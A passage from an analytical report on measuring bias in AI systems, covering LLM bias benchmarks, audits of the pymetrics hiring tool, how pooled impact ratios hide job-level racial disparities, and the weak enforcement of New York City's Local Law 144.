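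A developer can run the same questions after every update to catch regressions, in which behaviour that earlier work had corrected returns. If the share of stereotyped answers rose from 2% to 4% on 1,000 independent questions, the increase would be about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. BBQ hardly distinguished between the newest models in Guey and colleagues' study, but differences reappeared when they added older and smaller ones. It may therefore still help catch an update that makes a new model behave like an old one.

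Most of the evidence against benchmarks comes from comparing different models, which may differ in many ways. Two versions of the same model have more in common, so a change in the score could be a better sign of a change in behaviour, but the studies described here did not test this. A score used to warn of such a change also needs a margin of error. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

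Bias benchmarks are hardest to defend when a developer treats a low score as enough evidence to release a model. The models in Karvonen and Marks's experiment passed the simple test but favoured some candidates when the prompt named an employer. *Redirected, Not Removed* found more stereotyping in seven models on the kinds of bias that benchmarks cover least. Developers may be correcting mainly the biases they measure, although this correlation does not prove it.

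### What would settle their predictive value

A convincing study would record benchmark scores for many models, then measure how those models behave in use. Researchers could take real requests from several settings, such as hiring, medical advice and story writing, and change only the person's name, dialect or accent. They would need to report each setting separately, because a benchmark might predict bias in hiring but not in stories.

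Eight models are too few to test whether bias scores predict behavior in use, because only a correlation of about 0.71 or more would be statistically significant. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. Unreliable tests raise these numbers. If the true correlation is 0.7, but the benchmark has a reliability of 0.39 and the measure of behavior in realistic use has a reliability of 0.8, the expected observed correlation is only 0.39, and the study needs about 49 models. Models from the same developer tend to resemble each other, so the study would actually need more.

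The study should also check whether the benchmark predicts bias better than a model's general ability does. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning than with other bias tests, so a link between BBQ and fair treatment might only mean that more capable models do better at both.

To test whether benchmarks work as early warnings, researchers would have to follow individual models through a series of updates and check whether the models treat users worse when their scores get worse. They would have to include updates that the developer rejected because of a bad score, because the warning may have worked in those cases. OpenAI and other large developers already have the user requests and unreleased versions needed for this test, which outsiders lack.

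## Whether audits of deployed systems find the bias that remains

An audit of a system in use examines decisions about real people, so the auditor doesn't have to predict the system's behavior from a benchmark. It can still miss residual bias if it covers the wrong stage of the process or hides biased decisions by averaging them with others. Both problems arose with pymetrics, a US company whose software screens job applicants. The company tried to correct every model before release. Outside researchers approved its process in 2020, and its own staff later reported that its models treated groups nearly equally in use. In 2026, a much larger study found racial disparities in many of the jobs pymetrics screened for.

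### How pymetrics corrected its models

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, pymetrics had at least 50 of the employer's current staff play the games, then trained the model to distinguish them from other players in its database. The model recommended applicants who played like the staff.

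If most of those staff were white men, the model might favour applicants who played as white men tend to. pymetrics therefore tested each model on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group. It searched for a combination of game results that predicted well and kept the impact ratio at 0.8 or above, as the four-fifths rule requires. If it found none, it did not release a model. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) added that it checks models frequently after release, because the mix of applicants can affect the results.

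### What the earlier checks covered

Researchers at Northeastern University audited this process in the summer of 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how they protected their independence. pymetrics funded the work through a grant to the university, paid in full before the company saw the findings. The researchers published the contract and kept the right to report bad results. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that these four did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

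The auditors read pymetrics's source code and the records of seven client projects, including the full data for one. The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use race or sex as an input. The auditors also tried to get a biased model past the software's tests by using invented employee data, such as a staff of mostly white men, but failed. The software did not prevent pymetrics employees from skipping the tests. As a safeguard, the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee.

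Black players had more missing game results than others, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median for all players. This could have made the fairness test unreliable, so the auditors repeated it with six other ways of filling the gaps. The model they examined still passed at the cutoffs the company used.

Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded in their full report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that the company had passed. The audit covered only the standard process before release. The auditors did not examine the company's yearly checks on models in use, versions customised for particular clients, combinations of race and sex, or whether the games predict job performance. They also questioned whether the reference group resembled the applicants for any particular job. They considered the yearly checks a reasonable safeguard against that problem, but had not tested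 whether the checks worked.

The company's own researchers then examined 60 models that had screened about 400,000 candidates for 26 employers in 2019 and 2020. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black compared with white candidates and 0.98 for women compared with men, and the researchers concluded that the correction had worked. But the ratios for Black candidates had a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8, which the average alone would not show.

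### Four million applications

pymetrics later gave independent researchers its data from December 2018 to December 2022. The result was *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, in which Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The table shows the results for applicants who stated their race. Adverse impact again means a ratio below 0.8 with a statistically significant gap.

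| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share recommended, all positions together | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions together | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, before correcting for multiple tests | 8.5% | 17.6% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Adverse impact, after correcting | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

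Every group passed the four-fifths rule when all 772 positions were pooled. But 82 of the positions, assessed individually, had adverse impact on Black applicants even after the correction. Those 82 positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

To limit false alarms across hundreds of tests, Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the *m* results from the smallest *p*-value to the largest and finds the last one that satisfies

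$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05.$$

That result and all those ranked above it count as significant. On average, no more than 5% of the significant results should then be false alarms.

Chance cannot explain the uncorrected count either. If the four groups were treated equally in all 772 positions, Black applicants would do significantly worse than a given other group in about 2.5% of them. They would do significantly worse than at least one of the three other groups in at most 7.5%, or 58 positions. The study found 136 positions where the difference was significant and the ratio was also below 0.8.

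The affected positions fell well short of the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that if Black applicants had been recommended at the same rate as the most recommended group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications to these positions would have led to a recommendation, an average shortfall of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 25 points.

### How pooling hides a disparity

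Suppose a vendor screens for a warehouse job and a finance job, each with 1,000 applicants.

| | Black applicants | Recommended | White applicants | Recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 | 360 (60%) | 400 | 240 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 400 | 120 (30%) | 600 | 240 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 1,000 | 480 (48%) | 1,000 | 480 (48%) | 1.00 |

The finance model recommends Black applicants at three quarters of the white rate, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (*z* = 3.2). The pooled figures are equal because a larger share of Black applicants applied for the job with the higher recommendation rate. The Berkeley admissions data described earlier show the same effect in reverse.

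The researchers' Stanford HAI article, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives a different example, in which a tool favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. This is probably not the main explanation here, since only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants after the correction. More likely, the many positions with small gaps diluted the few with large ones. Spread across all applications from Black applicants, the shortfall in the 82 positions comes to about 7.4 points, which is more than the pooled gap of 5.8 points between Black and white applicants. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because white applicants were not the most recommended group in every position.

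The study also reports an average impact ratio of 0.84 across positions for Black applicants, lower than the pooled 0.90. Part of that difference arises because the ratio is biased downward in small samples, so the number of positions with statistically significant results is better evidence than the average.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that a purely pooled analysis reflects, at best, an incomplete reading of the federal guidelines, which were written to assess individual employers and call for records by job. A procedure reproduced by Wilson and colleagues, in which pymetrics told its staff to test each combination of position and location separately, supports their argument. A pooled figure is useful for comparing vendors, but it cannot show that a particular employer's model is fair.

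### What the study could not see

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. pymetrics had told the 2020 auditors that more than 75% of players answered its survey, and employers decide whether the company may ask about race. Much of the missing data may therefore be due to employers that didn't allow the question. If so, the study has little or no data on applicants' race for some employers.

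Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the harm. Their counts of people affected exclude applicants who did not state their race, and their analysis excludes positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated it. Both omissions make the totals too low, but they don't show that the true share of affected positions is above 10.6%. Employers that refused the survey might have a higher or lower share than those that allowed it.

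Low statistical power is another reason to expect missed cases. The average position had 2,404 applications, about 86 of which would be from applicants recorded as Black and 342 from applicants recorded as white. If the true recommendation rates were 46% for Black applicants and 58% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.8, a position of that size would meet both criteria only about half the time, even before the correction for multiple tests.

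Testing by position can also be too coarse. pymetrics screened applicants worldwide, and London was the most common city in the data. A position open in several countries might have white applicants mainly from Britain and Asian applicants mainly from India. A gap between the two groups could reflect differences between countries, and US employment law might not cover the job. Splitting each position by country would address this but leave even fewer people in each group.

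The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on which rejected applicants would have done the job well. Without it, the researchers could not calculate true positive rates or check whether the games predict performance. They also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that worked as well. They did not know whom employers hired, although they think employers are very likely to reject applicants the model does not recommend.

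The audits also left out combinations of race and sex. In the 2026 study, 8.5% of the positions tested had adverse impact on Black women, but those positions received 44% of Black women's applications. The 44% is not directly comparable with the 26% for all Black applicants, because it uses the most recommended combination of race and sex as the benchmark, which tends to be a higher standard.

### Failed correction or different applicants

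Grouping explains why earlier analyses missed the disparities, but not why they exist. One possibility is that the models passed bias tests before release and were then used on a different mix of applicants. Suppose a model recommends 80% of people who play quickly and 40% of those who play cautiously. In the reference group, half of the Black players and half of the white players are quick, so the model recommends 60% of each. If 25% of the Black applicants and 75% of the white applicants for a particular job are quick, the same model recommends 50% and 70%, a ratio of 0.71.

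Two facts make this plausible. The data contain 555 models for 1,746 positions, so a model that passed one test before release often screened applicants for several positions. The models recommended 58% of applicants per position on average, although pymetrics typically set the cutoff at the 50th percentile. If the percentiles came from a reference population, real applicants must have scored differently from that population.

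The correction may also have failed, or never taken place, for some models. A 29-point shortfall is a large change for a model that had recently passed. Clients of pymetrics could customise the fairness test or replace the four-fifths rule with another standard, and the 2020 audit made no claims about those versions. The company also used the same reference group to search for a fair model and to approve it, which makes the result look slightly too good. This is less likely to explain the shortfall, because with about 2,000 people in each racial group, chance error in the ratio is only about 0.03.

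It is also unclear what happened to models that failed the yearly checks. pymetrics told the auditors that it withdrew and replaced them, but if a model ran for months before its first check, its recommendations would still appear in the study. The published results therefore don't show whether failing models were fixed late or not at all.

### The vendor's response

Harver, the company's current owner, did not respond to a request for comment on the findings, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in the *Fortune* article *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

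Researchers at pymetrics had earlier argued that the fair comparison is with the tests employers would otherwise use, and the company could still make that argument. On traditional intelligence tests, the average gap between Black and white test-takers is usually estimated at one standard deviation. If half of white applicants passed such a test, only about 16% of Black applicants would, a ratio of 0.32. By that standard, even the results for many of the 82 positions may be an improvement. But the comparison does not show that pymetrics had removed as much of the disparity as it could, or that its checks after release worked.

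### Rejections across employers

An audit of one job also cannot show whether the same people are rejected for every job they apply to. Among people who applied to four positions screened by pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none of them. If the four decisions were independent and each rejected 42% of applicants, the average in the study, that share would be about 3%. pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, and some employers shared a model, so one bad result could count against an applicant at several companies.

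For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. They take this as a sign that relying on one vendor causes the repeated rejections. But the experiment's designers made the fictional applicants about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so even separate, fair employers would reject some of them repeatedly. Without data on job performance, the study cannot show how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor.

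### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. Employers must publish the audit, which must report selection rates and impact ratios by race, sex and combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, it reports the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

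The city's rules let auditors combine data from several employers. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the official example appears to merge all positions as well. An auditor who followed that example with the pymetrics data would report 0.90 for Black applicants and miss all 82 positions.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report put the share using applicant-tracking software above 98%. Of the audits collected, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Some revealed almost nothing about the tool in use. Auditors may use test data when they lack enough real data, and in one case they generated applicants' scores at random. Audits posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies using tools from the vendor HireVue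 contained identical results, probably from shared analyses, so a job seeker could not tell how a particular employer's tool behaved.

The rule for scored tools can also hide a disparity. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 people in each group score above the median, so the audit ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and all of them come from one group, the ratio of interview rates, which is the one that matters to applicants, is zero.

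Missing data caused further uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change each result. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* further applicants did not state their group, the group's selection rate must satisfy

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \le \text{rate} \le \frac{s+x}{a+x}.$$

Suppose an employer selected 45% of the 100 applicants known to be Black and 50% of the most selected group, a ratio of 0.90. If another 100 applicants did not state their race, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.45, holding the other group's rate fixed. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. The figure was 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same racial mix as the rest.

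Auditors could narrow these bounds by reporting how many of the applicants with missing data the tool selected. If it selected 50 of the 100 in the example, the ratio would be between 0.60 and 1.27. The law requires auditors to report only how many applicants have missing data.

### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found only 13 different audit reports. It is hard to know how many employers broke the law, because they largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. Of the 386 impact ratios in those reports, 96% were above 0.8, but these results may be skewed because an employer that expects a bad result has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to it.

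New York City has done little to check whether employers comply with Local Law 144, its law on AI in hiring. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for the law. The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to an announcement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants are least able to complain in these cases, because they may not know that software screened them.

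Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but those audits could still miss disparities in individual jobs unless the city also changes its rules on pooling.

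### How much remaining bias the law accepts

New York's law lets employers decide how much disparity is acceptable. Under US federal law, that depends on the reasons for the disparity, through the disparate-impact test described earlier. The 82 positions would be grounds for an investigation, but they do not by themselves prove that any employer acted illegally.

Federal support for that approach has weakened. Bommasani and colleagues note that Executive Order 14281, issued in 2025, placed disparate-impact liability under scrutiny, and in spring 2026 they considered its effect on future policy unclear. The EEOC's plan to rescind its guidelines would weaken federal support further. Enforcement would then depend more on lawsuits by applicants, who rarely have the data to prove a disparity.

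The European Union's AI Act, which classifies most hiring systems as high-risk, comes closest to regulating residual bias directly. Article 9, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to reduce the risks of high-risk systems until the remaining risk is acceptable. It sets no maximum disparity. Providers must test against measures and thresholds defined in advance, but a provider could choose a pooled ratio of 0.8 as its threshold and pass, as pymetrics would have. As of May 2026, the requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August, but the EU amended the act in July, so that date may have changed.

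### Access that would reveal the cause

An auditor could investigate why a position has adverse impact by rerunning its model on both the pre-release reference group and the actual applicants. The results would be easy to interpret because pymetrics models always give the same answer for the same data.

| Result on the reference group | Result on actual applicants | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
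| Fails | Fails | The correction failed or nobody applied it |
| Passes | Fails | The applicants differ from the reference group |
| Passes | Passes | An earlier version of the model caused the disparity |

The vendor would need to keep every version of each model, the dates it was in use and the results of each test. This is feasible, since pymetrics ran 495 models on a sample of 939 applicants for the 2026 study. But the data agreement expired at the end of 2025 and required the university to delete the data within a day, so the researchers can't simply run this comparison now.

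Published audits would also need to give figures for each position, along with how many applicants are of unknown race and how many of those the tool recommended. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that a public agency keep all audits in one place, in a format computers can read, and that employers stop overwriting old ones. Each audit would name the version of the tool and the period the data cover. An outsider could then check whether a disparity shrank after the vendor replaced a model.

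Bias would remain hard to detect in jobs with few applicants. Reliably detecting a drop in the recommendation rate from 58% to 46% takes about 290 applicants in each group, more than many positions will ever have from a minority group. Auditors could group similar jobs that use the same model, or use the pooling methods described earlier. Testing whether the model rejects good candidates is even harder, because the employer would have to hire some of the people the model rejected, just as a lender would have to lend to some of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

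Vendors have little reason to volunteer for audits. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage companies from sharing data or asking applicants their race. They suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms. Without such a rule, outsiders will mostly be able to examine only the companies that expect to do well.
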